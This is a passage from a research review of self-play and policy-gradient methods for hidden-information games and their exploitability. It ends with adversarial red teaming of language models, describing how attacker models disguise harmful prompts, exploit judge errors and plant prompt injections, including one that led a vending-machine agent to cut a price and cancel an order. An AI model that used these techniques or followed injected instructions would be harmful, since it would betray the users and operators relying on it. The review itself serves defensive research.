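| Liar's dice, two five-sided dice each | 15.7 | 0.018 |
| Dark hex, 3 by 3 | 6.1 | 1.000 |
| Abrupt dark hex, 3 by 3 | 27.3 | 0.384 |
| Phantom tic-tac-toe | 6.0 | 0.667 |
| Abrupt phantom tic-tac-toe | 23.3 | 0.550 |

In liar's dice, players roll in secret and take turns making higher claims about all the dice until one calls the other a liar. The other four games are ordinary and abrupt versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex in which the opponent's moves are hidden. In Hex, players try to connect opposite edges of the board. A player who picks an occupied cell chooses again in the ordinary versions but loses the turn in the abrupt ones.

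Payoffs run from −1 to 1, so exploitability can't exceed 1. Dark hex is unusual because the first player can force a win without randomizing. The second player always loses to perfect play, so only the first player's policy affects exploitability. This game therefore tests whether an agent can find a winning plan rather than how well it randomizes.

### The 7,000 runs

The comparison included seven algorithms. Neural fictitious self-play (NFSP) represented fictitious play, PSRO represented double oracle, and ESCHER represented CFR. The generic policy gradient methods were PPO, MMD and phasic policy gradient (PPG), a relative of PPO that trains its value estimates partly in a separate phase. The seventh algorithm was Regularized Nash Dynamics (R-NaD).

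Rudolph and colleagues first tried 50 random combinations of settings for each algorithm in each game, with three random seeds per combination. They obtained most settings by multiplying a default value by a power of two between ⅛ and 8. They then reran the best five combinations with ten new seeds each. The new seeds matter because the best result among 50 combinations is probably due in part to luck. The first stage took 5,250 runs and the second took 1,750, with 10 million steps per run.

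PPO, MMD and PPG performed best, about equally well. NFSP and R-NaD matched them in a few cases but usually did worse. ESCHER was uncompetitive in all five games. PSRO did badly in both versions of phantom tic-tac-toe and in abrupt dark hex. In ordinary dark hex, several PSRO settings found an equilibrium with only some seeds. Matches between the trained agents gave a similar ranking.

The next table shows how far some of these methods were from equilibrium. The PSRO columns describe the 50 combinations of settings, only a tenth of which did better than the figure in the second column. The MMD figures are approximate and come from a check of the code against earlier results. The last two columns show exact tabular algorithms, which went through the entire game 512 times.

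| Game | PSRO, best tenth | PSRO, median | MMD | Exact fictitious play | Exact discounted CFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark hex | 0.72 | 1.00 | – | Below 0.001 | Below 0.001 |
| Abrupt dark hex | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.193 | 0.0010 |
| Phantom tic-tac-toe | 0.79 | 0.99 | 0.14 | 0.102 | 0.0004 |
| Abrupt phantom tic-tac-toe | 0.80 | 0.99 | – | 0.287 | 0.0004 |

With typical settings, PSRO was about as exploitable as a policy can be. MMD was much less exploitable but still far from equilibrium. Fictitious play remained quite exploitable even with exact best responses, so neural networks are not the only reason for its slow progress. Exact CFR came very close to equilibrium, so ESCHER's poor result reflects the difficulty of estimating regrets with neural networks from sampled games, not a weakness of regret minimization.

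### Was the comparison fair?

Rudolph and colleagues themselves tuned the methods they expected to lose, and they urge readers to scrutinize that tuning. They published every run and took most default settings from outside sources. Still, the policy gradient methods started with an entropy weight of 0.05, taken from earlier work with MMD on some of the same games, while many NFSP settings came from an example for Leduc hold'em, a far smaller game. ESCHER did not have this disadvantage, because its developers had chosen most of its defaults for phantom tic-tac-toe and a larger version of dark hex.

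NFSP and PSRO also used deep Q-learning to learn their best responses, so some of their deficit may come from Q-learning rather than from NFSP's averaging or PSRO's population.

The budget of 10 million steps is a more serious limitation for PSRO, which needs a whole training run for every new policy. Preliminary tests suggested that all the algorithms would have kept improving with more steps. Rudolph and colleagues let each PSRO policy train for up to 20 times as many games, and the results got worse. But the total budget stayed the same, so PSRO trained fewer policies.

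The comparison included only the original versions of NFSP and PSRO, although dozens of variants exist, including self-play PSRO. Four of the five games are also similar to one another and played on a 3-by-3 board.

Rudolph and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits and say they have not established the hypothesis. Their results are strong evidence that researchers should tune PPO properly before dismissing it, but weaker evidence against population-based methods and regret minimization in general.

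### Comparisons with better-matched learners

In *NashPG*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) later removed the difference in learners by training the best responses in NFSP and PSRO with PPO. Their own method, NashPG, is PPO with a moving reference policy like R-NaD's. In all but the smallest of seven games, they trained each method for 250,000 updates where they could.

NFSP and PSRO often still converged more slowly than NashPG, and in some games they never matched the regularized methods. This makes it less likely that Q-learning alone explains the earlier result. However, Yu and colleagues used the same learning rate and other shared settings for all the methods, and these may not have suited NFSP and PSRO.

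They also replaced R-NaD's update rule with PPO's while keeping R-NaD's moving reference policy. This closed most of the gap to NashPG in the larger games, but it could make R-NaD worse in Kuhn and Leduc poker. R-NaD's problem in large games therefore seems to be its update rule, and the opposite result in the poker games shows that findings from tiny games can fail to hold in larger ones.

The ranking of regularized methods also varies between larger games. Holeček and Lisý ran MMD with the general-purpose settings from the 7,000-run study. In 13-card Goofspiel, trained attackers won about twice as much against MMD as against R-NaD. In Battleship, they won slightly less against MMD, but the difference was within the variation between runs. The Goofspiel result doesn't contradict the policy gradient hypothesis, since R-NaD uses neither a population nor regret minimization. But it shows that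 settings that work well for one group of games may not transfer to another.

### Evidence that policy gradients can improve further

*GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Fan and Farina, 2026) used three of the same games, liar's dice and the two abrupt ones. Its tuned versions of PPO, MMD and PPG were less exploitable than those in the original study. Some of the improvement may come from longer training. Each run used about 4.1 million games, and a decisive game on a 3-by-3 board takes at least five moves, so agents in the two board games trained for at least roughly 20 million steps.

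They then removed a source of noise, which further reduced exploitability by more than 15%. PPO estimates an action's value partly from what happens after it, including the random actions that both players choose later. This noise fades in a single-agent task as the policy settles on the best actions, but it persists in these games because good policies remain random.

In matching pennies, for example, suppose player 1 shows heads and player 2 then chooses at random without seeing it. Player 1 wins or loses 1, although heads is worth 0 on average. Fan and Farina train a network to estimate the value of every action and average over the later choices instead of relying on the sampled one. This added only about 5% to the computation.

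Their exploitability tests included no population or CFR methods, so the results raise the standard for those methods but don't show that they fail to meet it.

### Where plain PPO falls short

One result from *BluffJAX*, Reddi and colleagues' fast software library of ten hidden-information games, seems to favour averaging. PPO oscillated in Kuhn and Leduc poker, while NFSP with PPO as its best-response learner was less exploitable in both. Neither reached optimal play in Leduc.

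These runs were baselines for the library rather than a tuned comparison, and both games are tiny, so the results are weak evidence against a hypothesis about well-tuned methods in large games. They do suggest that averaging can make PPO less dependent on careful tuning. The hypothesis is also hard to refute because it covers only well-tuned methods, so a defender can blame any bad result on poor tuning.

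Another objection is that the five benchmark games are too easy to explore. In *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games*, Lanier, Monette and colleagues (2026) point out that video games require long sequences of coordinated actions before a strategic choice has any effect. They built games with this property whose exploitability is still easy to calculate. To play rock, for example, an agent must walk across a grid to the rock square before time runs out. If it reaches no square, it forfeits, which scores worse than a normal loss.

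*EMAgnet* (Maidment, Lanier and colleagues, 2026) found that PPO with an entropy bonus struggled in these games. In a biased version of rock-paper-scissors, it learned almost nothing for about 7 million steps when the bonus fell at a constant rate. Under another schedule, it remained highly exploitable throughout. A strong bonus rewards random walking, which usually ends in a forfeit. By the time the bonus is weak enough for the agent to reach the squares reliably, it is too weak to keep the agent mixing between them.

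Their remedy penalizes the policy for drifting from a moving average of its own network parameters. As the agent learns to avoid forfeits, the averaged network also comes to avoid them, so the penalty no longer encourages forfeiting. This version converged within 2 million steps. The averaged network was also usually less exploitable than the latest one, so a form of averaging that takes little compute can still help. Maidment and colleagues did not test PSRO, NFSP or CFR, which might also have struggled to explore these games.

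Games with continuous actions, such as poker with freely chosen bet sizes, provide the clearest case for a population. PPO normally represents such a choice with a single Gaussian, which cannot closely approximate the best policy if that policy plays −1 half the time and 1 half the time. *Regularized Policy Gradient with Learned Mixtures of Gaussians* (Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) lets the network mix several Gaussians and adds MMD's penalty.

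Their method did better than NFSP, and they report matching or beating PSRO's final policies with 3.5 to 5.5 times fewer samples. However, PSRO came closer to equilibrium in some games with longer training. Each new policy in PSRO's population adds another curve to the mixture, while the network's number of curves is fixed. Here the population helps by widening the range of possible policies, and a more flexible network might do the same.

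### What would settle the question

Researchers have improved both game-theoretic algorithms and policy gradient methods, but they have not compared the improved versions with each other. Xu and colleagues compared their newer neural CFR algorithms with NFSP, older policy gradient methods and earlier versions of neural CFR, but not with PPO or MMD. Fan and Farina tested policy gradient methods without including the newer neural CFR algorithms.

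A decisive test would include the best current versions of PSRO and neural CFR, tuned by researchers who want them to win. PSRO would use PPO to learn its best responses. Every method would get the same number of tuning runs and enough training for its exploitability to level off. The games would need to differ from one another more than the original five do, and some should be hard to explore, like those of Lanier and colleagues.

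If PSRO or neural CFR then had clearly lower exact exploitability than tuned PPO in several unrelated games, the hypothesis would be false. A large improvement is possible, since exact CFR reached an exploitability hundreds of times lower than MMD's in phantom tic-tac-toe. If neither method did better even with long training, there would be little reason to spend the extra computation they need in games of this size.

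Measuring exploitability in larger games would still require trained attackers. *FootsiesGym* (2026) uses them in a fighting game, training PPO opponents against finished agents from PPO, EMAgnet and prioritized fictitious self-play, which chooses past opponents as AlphaStar's league did. Since attackers give only lower bounds on exploitability, a close result between two methods would not show which is harder to exploit.

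## How exploitable agents trained at scale remain

StarCraft II, Dota 2 and full-size Stratego are far too large for anyone to compute a best response. Researchers instead look for weaknesses in agents for these games through public ladders, matches against experts, and attackers trained against a frozen copy of the agent. Some of these tests are much more thorough than others, so an agent with no known weakness may simply have faced a less thorough test.

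### What each test can show

A ladder rating measures how well an agent does against the opponents it is matched with, so rare exploits barely affect the rating. If one opponent in a hundred knows a strategy that always beats the agent, the agent has a 74% chance of playing 30 games without meeting such an opponent, and over thousands of games the weakness lowers its win rate by only about one percentage point. Ladder players also have little reason to look for such a strategy if they don't know they are facing a program that will repeat its mistakes.

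An expert who plays the same frozen agent many times can look for mistakes and return to them. This is a much harder test if the expert knows that the agent won't adapt, has time to study it and has a reason to win. But the total score can be misleading. If an agent wins eight of the first ten games and two of the last ten, the series is tied, but the expert has probably learned how to beat the agent. Short series also leave wide margins of error. If the games are independent, a 10–10 result is compatible with a long-run win rate from 27% to 73%. An agent can also be so much better than its opponent that it keeps winning even after the opponent finds a weakness.

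A trained attacker can play millions of games against a frozen agent, but its winnings are only a lower bound on exploitability. Some weaknesses attackers find depend on quirks of the simulator's rules that human players would never encounter.

### AlphaStar and ROA-Star

The final AlphaStar agents played 30 games with each of StarCraft II's three races on Battle.net, the game's official matchmaking service. Their ratings put them above 99.8% of the roughly 90,000 ranked players on the European server. To keep opponents from adapting, Vinyals and colleagues had the agents play anonymously and spread the games over several accounts. They had stopped a test of an earlier version after 50 games because they could no longer hide its identity from opponents. They acknowledge that games played under these conditions do not directly measure how exploitable AlphaStar is under repeated play.

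Even in these games, AlphaStar was weak against uncommon strategies such as the cannon rush. Huang and colleagues explain that AlphaStar rarely scouts effectively, so it often lacks information about its opponent's plans. An expert who could play AlphaStar repeatedly would probably have used such strategies much more often.

Huang and colleagues designed their test of ROA-Star to give people that opportunity. They invited three professionals, ranked 19th, 25th and 39th in the world among Protoss players, to play 20 games each, all Protoss against Protoss on one map. Each professional played two sessions of ten games, a week apart, and could study replays during the breaks. The researchers encouraged them to try different ways of finding a weakness. Each player could choose to be paid either a flat 100 yuan per game or 150 yuan for a win and 50 for a loss.

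ROA-Star beat Cyan 12–8 and drew 10–10 with each of Jieshi and MacSed. Only Cyan chose the flat fee, but one player is too few to show whether the incentive mattered.

ROA-Star's win rate fell as the professionals learned more about it, but Huang and colleagues conclude that none of them found a strategy that could keep beating the agent. That conclusion is somewhat generous. ROA-Star won the opening best-of-five against every player, but Jieshi and MacSed finished level with it, so each must have won at least eight of the last 15 games. The series was too short to show whether they would have kept improving.

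ROA-Star also played two best-of-three matches against herO, then the world's second-ranked Protoss player, winning the first 2–0 and losing the second 1–2. These results show that ROA-Star is competitive with the best human players, but not that it is hard to exploit.

### OpenAI Five

Dota 2 is a video game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. OpenAI Five controlled all five characters on its team with copies of one neural network. It trained for ten months with PPO, playing 80% of its games against the current version of itself and the rest against older versions. In April 2019, it beat the world champions, Team OG, 2–0.

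In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) report that they opened their agent to the public for four days to find out whether creative play could consistently exploit it. According to WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena*, the agent did not learn during this period, so any weakness would remain until the end.

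OpenAI Five won 7,215 of the 7,257 games. In 3,140 of those wins, the human team abandoned the game, sometimes right after the teams chose their heroes. Excluding abandoned games lowers the win rate only from 99.4% to 99.0%. However, the 3,193 teams played an average of 2.3 games each, so most had little chance to learn from their defeats. GamesBeat reported that players spent an average of two and a half hours playing against the agent, though one person spent nearly 30.

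At least one team found a repeatable way to beat OpenAI Five. Twenty-nine teams won at least once, but Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) reported that one team caused ten of the agent's 42 losses. ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2* described these wins as a streak built on split-pushing, or attacking different parts of the map at once instead of gathering for large fights. This fits Berner and colleagues' observation that the agent relied heavily on large group battles.

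Luck is unlikely to explain the streak, since even a team with a 50% chance of winning each game would win any given ten in a row only about once in a thousand times. Yet the ten losses together lowered OpenAI Five's overall win rate by just 0.14 percentage points.

The public games also left out some possible attacks, because OpenAI Five supported only 17 of Dota 2's 117 heroes and the rules banned several items. In a 2018 exhibition described by OpenAI, an earlier version chose its own heroes for the first two games and estimated its chances of winning at 95% and 76%. The audience gave it a deliberately bad line-up for the third game, and its estimate fell to 2.9%. OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) reports that the agent later lost two close games to top players with line-ups chosen by a third party. A skilled player may therefore be able to gain a large advantage during hero selection.

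The clearest evidence that OpenAI Five was exploitable is that another agent, Rerun, beat its final version in over 98% of games. Berner and colleagues trained Rerun from scratch to test their training method, taking two months and about a fifth of the computing power used for OpenAI Five. Rerun trained by self-play and not specifically to attack OpenAI Five. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, its win rate puts OpenAI Five's exploitability at 0.96 or more out of a maximum of 1, even though OpenAI Five beat the world champions and over 99% of public challengers.

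### Ataraxos

Ataraxos faced a more demanding human test than AlphaStar did. Its opponent, the four-time world champion Pim Niemeijer, has spent over 600 weeks at the top of the rankings. The 20 games took place over three weeks, which gave him time to prepare between them. Sokota and colleagues told him the agent would not adapt to his play. They paid him $1,000 to take part, plus $100 per win and $50 per draw.

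Niemeijer won one game against Ataraxos, drew four and lost 15. If the games were independent, an equally strong player would win at most one of the 16 decisive games in only about one in 3,900 such series. Vincent de Boer, a three-time world champion, thought the agent's inability to adapt was a large handicap.

The result makes it unlikely that Niemeijer found a weakness large enough to offset the agent's advantage. It doesn't rule out a weakness that takes more than 20 games to find, or one that a human player wouldn't think to look for.

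Visitors to the 2025 Stratego World Championship played another 40 games against Ataraxos and won two. DeepNash played a similar set of games at the 2023 championship, winning 19 and losing nine. It lost to most of the highest-ranked players who faced it, including Niemeijer. Its win rate there was well below the 84% it had achieved against weaker opponents on the Gravon website, which shows how much a ladder result can depend on the opponents.

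Barrage Stratego, a faster variant with eight pieces per player, provided a longer test of repeated play. Sokota and colleagues trained a separate agent for it with the same methods. Niemeijer first played 50 games against this agent without search, winning 21, losing 26 and drawing three. He then played 50 games against the version with search, which arranged its pieces the same way, winning 14, losing 31 and drawing five. Whatever he learned about the agent in the first series did not make up for the improvement from search.

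### The Generals.io agent

The Generals.io agent was tested for much longer, but in ordinary ladder games rather than prearranged matches. Straka and colleagues kept one frozen version on the public ladder for two months. Counting some later games, it beat Mithraaaa, whom the community regards as the best player of all time, 189–67. It beat shimatetsu, the other highest-rated human, 32–18.

Mithraaaa therefore had more than ten times as many games to find a weakness as Niemeijer had in classic Stratego. Straka and colleagues do not report how the win rate changed during the two months, but the same version won 12 of its 15 games against these two people afterwards, so there is no sign that they had learned to beat it. None of the 24 opponents who played at least ten games during the two months won more than they lost, and the closest record was 12–9.

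This is better evidence than a ladder rating usually provides, because some strong players played the same agent many times. But nobody paid them to find weaknesses, and they may have been playing normally instead of experimenting. Generals.io also creates a new map for every game, which makes a fixed sequence of moves harder to repeat.

### Trained attackers

Timbers and colleagues tested a trained attacker on a strong AlphaZero-style Go program that they had trained themselves. Even without search, the program had won every game against two established Go programs, Pachi and GNU Go. The attacker combines search with a neural network that learns which moves beat its target, and training it took a day on 68 specialized processors.

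The attacker learned to beat the program no matter how much the program searched before each move, but more search made the weakness take much longer to find. In the games it won, the attacker waited until the board was almost full before passing. The program then passed too, which ended the game, and the computer's scoring rules gave the attacker the win. Human players would first remove stones that could not avoid capture, and the program would have won under that scoring.

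The program's network predicted a certain win in these positions until the game ended. It also gave passing such a low probability that the search considered it too late to correct the mistake. Timbers and colleagues suspect that the program saw similar boards only at the start of training and had since forgotten that they lead to a loss. The weakness is real under the rules the program trained on, but it reveals little about how the program would do against people. Training against known attacks does not reliably fix such weaknesses, since Go programs trained this way have still lost to new attackers.

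The same team's failure to exploit later versions of its chess program is no more reassuring. Even with search, that program could not beat the standard chess engine Stockfish above level 5, so an off-the-shelf engine would probably have been a better attacker than the one the team trained.

Newer attacks have had similar results. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) describes attacks on Solly, an agent for the bluffing game Liar's Poker. The attackers' winnings fell as Solly advanced, but they still gained about 0.25 units per round against the more advanced versions. The decline suggests that training made Solly harder to exploit, though the attackers' networks may also have been too small to fully exploit a better opponent.

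In the Street Fighter experiment, attackers beat agents trained with every method, and *Reinforcement Learning* concludes that none of the methods came close to an equilibrium. When both players had learned separately with PPO, attackers won 96% of games from one side of the screen and 91% from the other.

### Scale, training scheme or game?

The table brings these cases together. Scores list the agent's wins first, then its losses and any draws.

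| Agent | Training scheme | Test | Result | What the test leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar | League with exploiters; human data | 90 anonymous ladder games | Above 99.8% of ranked players; easy losses to the cannon rush | How often a prepared expert would win |
| ROA-Star | League with directed exploiters; human data | 20 games against each of three professionals | 12–8, 10–10, 10–10 | Whether the professionals would have kept improving |
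| OpenAI Five | Self-play, with 20% of games against past versions | 7,257 public games | Won 99.4%; one team won ten in a row | How well the winning strategy would work for other teams |
| OpenAI Five | As above | Games against Rerun | Lost over 98% | Whether people could exploit the same weaknesses |
| Ataraxos | Regularized self-play; search during play | 20 games against a four-time world champion | 15–1–4 | Whether a trained attacker would win |
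| Generals.io agent | Self-play with a bonus for random play | Two months on a public ladder | Won 82.5%; beat the two highest-rated humans | Whether paid experts or trained attackers would win |
| AlphaZero-style Go program | Self-play with search | Trained attacker | Attacker learned to win reliably | Whether it has weaknesses under human scoring |
| Solly | Self-play | Trained attackers | Lost about 0.25 units per round | How much a stronger attacker would win |
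| Street Fighter agents | Several, including PSRO and a league | Trained attackers | Lost more than half their games | Whether much longer training would help |

Scale alone does not explain the pattern. AlphaStar and OpenAI Five used enormous computing power, yet people found strategies that beat both. DeepNash cost hundreds of times as much to train as Ataraxos and did worse at the same kind of event. But giving the same agent more computation does seem to help. Solly became harder to exploit as it trained, and the Go program became harder to attack when it searched more.

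The evidence for any particular training scheme is also weak. Of these tests, only the Street Fighter experiment compared several schemes on the same game with the same kind of attacker, and attackers beat agents trained with every one. ROA-Star did defend successfully when a professional tried the cannon rush, which suggests that directed exploiters and better scouting can fix particular weaknesses. However, its designers already knew that AlphaStar had this weakness.

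The game probably matters more. In StarCraft II and Dota 2, a strategy can require thousands of coordinated actions, so an agent may never face some workable human strategies in training. Moves in Stratego and Generals.io are simpler, so self-play may cover more of the strategies people are likely to try. But simple moves are not enough to make an agent secure, since a trained attacker found positions that a program badly misjudged even in Go, which has simple moves and no hidden information.

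Much of the apparent difference may therefore come from how the agents were tested. Ataraxos and the Generals.io agent have the best records against people, relative to how hard those people could try, but neither team reports training an attacker against its finished agent. Attackers have found exploitable weaknesses in agents for other games, so it would be surprising if neither of these agents had one. Both teams have published their code, so other researchers could check.

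## Whether the methods carry over to language models

Language models also face opponents who search for weaknesses. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to give harmful help its developer trained it to refuse. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in something an agent reads, such as an email or web page, that diverts the agent from the user's task. Developers call the search for such attacks red teaming, and several groups now treat it as a game between an attacker model and a defender model.

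### Self-RedTeam

In Self-RedTeam, which Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, one language model plays both roles:

1. The attacker receives a prompt, which is equally likely to be harmful or harmless.
2. It rewrites the prompt, making a harmful request look innocent or a harmless one look suspicious. (Half of the training prompts skip this step and go to the defender unchanged.)
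3. The same model, now as defender, sees only the resulting prompt and answers it. Both roles can reason privately first.
4. A separate model, WildGuard, judges whether the prompt was harmful, whether the response was harmful, and whether the defender refused.
5. A policy gradient method updates the model for both roles, with a penalty for moving away from the original model.

The defender's reward has one part for harmlessness and one for refusing only when it should. If each part is worth 1, the main cases are:

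| Prompt | Defender's response | Harmlessness | Refusal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refuses | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Harmful | Gives harmful help | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Harmless | Gives harmless help | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Harmless | Refuses | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The attacker's game reward is the opposite of the defender's. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, a defender that refuses everything earns an average reward of 1, while one that tells them apart earns an average of 2. The attacker also earns a bonus when it rewrites a harmful prompt into another harmful one, or a harmless prompt into another harmless one, which keeps the mix balanced.

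Liu and colleagues compared this with training the defender on a fixed set of prompts. The table shows results for a model with 14 billion parameters. They also trained both versions on ordinary conversations to preserve their general usefulness.

| Test | Original model | Fixed prompts | Self-RedTeam |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak, disguised attacks that succeed | 74.2% | 50.5% | 37.2% |
| HarmBench, disguised attacks that succeed | 13.1% | 8.4% | 6.4% |
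| "Do Anything Now" attacks that succeed | 21.7% | 10.4% | 10.6% |
| XSTest, harmless prompts answered | 95.6% | 96.9% | 96.3% |

Self-play clearly helped on WildJailbreak without making the model refuse everything. But X-Teaming, an attack method that plans a conversation over several turns, still succeeded 66% of the time, down from 76%.

### What the equilibrium guarantee requires

Liu and colleagues prove that at a Nash equilibrium, the defender responds safely to every prompt. Suppose an unsafe response scores −1, a safe one at least 0, and a refusal exactly 0. If some prompt always drew an unsafe response, the attacker could send it every time and the defender would score −1. But the defender can guarantee 0 by refusing everything, so no such prompt can exist at equilibrium. Liu and colleagues stress that the theorem describes an equilibrium and doesn't show that training reaches one.

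The guarantee is also weaker than it sounds. In this simplified game, a defender that refuses everything can be part of an equilibrium, because if the attacker sends only prompts that deserve a refusal, neither side gains by changing. Wen, He and colleagues (2026) add in *MAGIC* that the theorem guarantees safety only on average. On a prompt the attacker doesn't normally send, a defender could respond unsafely 10% of the time and still average 0.35 by earning 0.5 the rest of the time. They therefore aim for a stricter equilibrium in which the defender responds optimally to every possible prompt, but acknowledge that computing one exactly is generally intractable for language models.

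The guarantees for games like poker rest on four premises, which hold only partly here.

The rules of the game are fixed during training but can change after deployment. Self-RedTeam's game ends after one exchange, whereas a real attacker can continue the conversation, and each new tool an agent is given creates another way to attack it. An equilibrium of the training game does not guarantee that the model will withstand moves the game left out.

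Self-RedTeam's game reward is zero-sum, though its bonuses are not. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) also gives the attacker and defender opposed payoffs, arguing that this stops both sides from raising their scores together. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) argued against a zero-sum game because attackers and defenders don't have exactly opposite goals.

The choice of reward affects which weaknesses an attacker looks for. In *CoER* (2026), Zhang, Xiao and colleagues train tool-using agents against prompt injections. If an attack fails, the attacker gets the same reward whether or not the agent completes its task, so it gains nothing from attacks that merely stop the agent from working. In *AgentSafeEvo* (2026), the attacker's reward is the negative of the defender's average reward, which includes usefulness, so such attacks increase the attacker's reward.

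**A reliable judge.** The rules of chess settle who won, but a model or automatic check that judges text can be wrong, and training rewards attackers for exploiting its mistakes. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker that asked for a reply in Chinese, which triggered a check meant to catch forbidden symbols. Self-RedTeam's gains also appeared when other judges scored the responses, so they don't seem to be an artefact of its own judge. Still, the theorem only guarantees responses that the judge rates as safe.

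Pahwa, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Peer Pressure*, largely avoid this problem in code security. Their attacker hides a flaw in a code change and is rewarded only if the change passes its tests and a real exploit works. There is no comparable test for whether advice is harmful.

The premise that a best response can be computed fails completely for language models, because nobody can search every possible prompt. Researchers have to rely on trained attackers instead, which give only lower bounds on how exploitable a model is.

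### One attacker or several

In *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2023) applied PSRO, which adds best responses to a growing population, to red teaming. Attacker and defender models with 3 billion parameters held three-round conversations, and a separate model scored how harmful the defender's replies were. Training also rewarded new attackers for variety. Over 15 iterations, measured exploitability, summed over both players, fell from 6.2 to about 0.8. But this measure covers only mixtures of models they had trained, so the true value could be much higher.

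The population's attackers beat a defender trained against one fixed attacker, and its defenders resisted an attacker trained against one fixed defender. This supports training against changing opponents, but it doesn't show that several attackers are better than one that keeps learning.

It isn't clear how much a learning attacker improves security. Wen and colleagues trained one defender against a frozen attacker and another against an attacker that kept learning. Disguised WildJailbreak attacks succeeded 12.7% of the time against the first defender and 19.8% against the second. However, the first answered only 81.2% of XSTest's harmless prompts, while the second answered 94.5%. Training against a learning attacker seems to have helped mainly by reducing needless refusals.

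Attackers can also lose variety during training, as overspecialized agents do in games. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, 86.3% of its attacks used the same tactic, whereas no tactic exceeded 30% in self-play. But *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) found that attack variety tends to collapse even when both sides learn, which may leave the defender weak against unfamiliar attacks.

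Pahwa and colleagues report that a single attacker–defender pair settles on one strategy and stops learning. They instead train four attackers and four defenders, and replace the weakest from time to time. They score each model relative to another model on the same task, which cancels out differences in difficulty. This worked as well as comparing repeated attempts by one model, and running the checks took half the resources. Applied to jailbreaks, the method cut attack success from 36.0% to 4.6%. Attack success was 8.9% with the existing WildGuard filter, but comparing the method with WildGuard doesn't isolate the effect of the population.

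Zhang and colleagues more directly test whether keeping past opponents helps. The table shows how a 9-billion-parameter agent performed against an attacker that adapts its injections during a task.

| Training | Attacks that succeed | Tasks completed safely |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.3% | 39.6% |
| Fixed attacks | 31.0% | 46.7% |
| Current attacker only | 28.1% | 52.9% |
| Current and past attackers | 25.8% | 54.8% |
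| As above, then imitation of safe examples | 0.2% | 76.2% |

Training against past opponents helped a little, though each result comes from a single trained agent. Imitating examples from stronger language models helped far more. Those models had completed tasks safely while the trained attackers tried to divert them. When the researchers instead collected examples under fixed attacks, 9.0% of attacks still succeeded. The pool of attackers was thus more useful for generating difficult examples than as opponents to train against.

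### OpenAI's automated attacker

GPT-Red, which OpenAI trained to find prompt injections, is the largest published use of this approach. Its training took about as much compute as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent production model.

In each training task, the attacker may edit only one thing the defender reads, such as a search result or an unimportant file. It can test attacks on the defender before submitting one. The attacker earns a reward if its attack is valid and succeeds. The defender has to resist the attack and finish the user's task, so it can't succeed by doing nothing.

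In early experiments with one defender, attackers often settled on a narrow class of attacks, but when they faced many defenders they learned to look for each one's particular weakness. Wallace and colleagues also checked for forgetting, using a test like the one used in coevolution. Later attackers were almost always better than earlier ones against every saved version of the defender, so this training run showed little sign of cycling.

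GPT-Red found more successful attacks than human red-teamers in scenarios from a 2025 competition. It also manipulated a real vending-machine agent into cutting a price to $0.50 and cancelling another customer's order. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. In the competition scenarios, fewer than 4% of GPT-Red's attempts succeeded against GPT-5.6. On harder sets of attacks and tasks left out of training, GPT-5.6's success rate ranged from just over 50% to 89%.

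Wallace and colleagues say robustness "remains far from solved". GPT-Red has had less training on images, jailbreaks, and attacks spread over several turns. They caution that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red does not.

### Attackers trained after the defender

Few of these projects trained a new attacker against the finished defender. Self-RedTeam and MAGIC instead tested their defenders with existing adaptive attack methods. MAGIC's defender still complied with 85.4% of harmful requests when X-Teaming could try up to ten strategies on each. GPT-Red had trained against models up to GPT-5.5, so its low success rate against GPT-5.6 doesn't show how well an attacker trained against GPT-5.6 would do.

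Zhang and colleagues came closest when they froze their final defender and continued training an existing attacker against it. The attacker's success rate never exceeded 0.59%. This is encouraging, but the attacker was built on the same base model as the defender, and they acknowledge that a different kind of attacker might find weaknesses it missed. Two of their other results support that caution. When four saved attackers each got two attempts at every task, at least one attempt succeeded on 5.0% of tasks. On a separate benchmark of attacks written by GPT-5.4, 14.1% succeeded.

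*SecPO* (2026) reports a similar remaining weakness. The strongest adaptive attack method then available succeeded in 8.8% of attacks on its defender, which was trained partly on adversarial examples, compared with 78.8% for an earlier defence. The remaining failures still matter if an attacker can keep trying until one attack succeeds.

### Code-Space Response Oracles

Language models can also help solve ordinary games. In *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026), Hennes, Li and colleagues keep PSRO's population and payoff table but have a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, write each new policy as a Python program. The prompt contains the rules of the game and either the source code or a summary of the opponents in the current equilibrium mixture.

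They tested three ways to produce a program. The simplest was to accept the model's first attempt. The second was to ask the model for up to ten revisions if the program lost to the mixture. The third was to evolve many programs at once with AlphaEvolve, which also discovered new regret-minimization rules.

The games were rock-paper-scissors repeated 1,000 times and Leduc hold'em repeated for 100 hands. The table shows average winnings per match against a set of test opponents (43 in rock-paper-scissors and three in Leduc), followed by the loss to the most damaging of them.

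| Method | Rock-paper-scissors: average | Worst loss | Leduc: average | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt | 130.2 | 66.7 | 40.4 | 19.6 |
| Up to ten revisions | 99.3 | 31.6 | 43.8 | 9.8 |
| AlphaEvolve | 50.5 | 25.2 | 49.3 | 4.4 |
| PSRO with neural networks | −108.9 | 423.2 | 13.3 | 58.4 |
| CFR+ | – | – | 39.8 | 0.0 |

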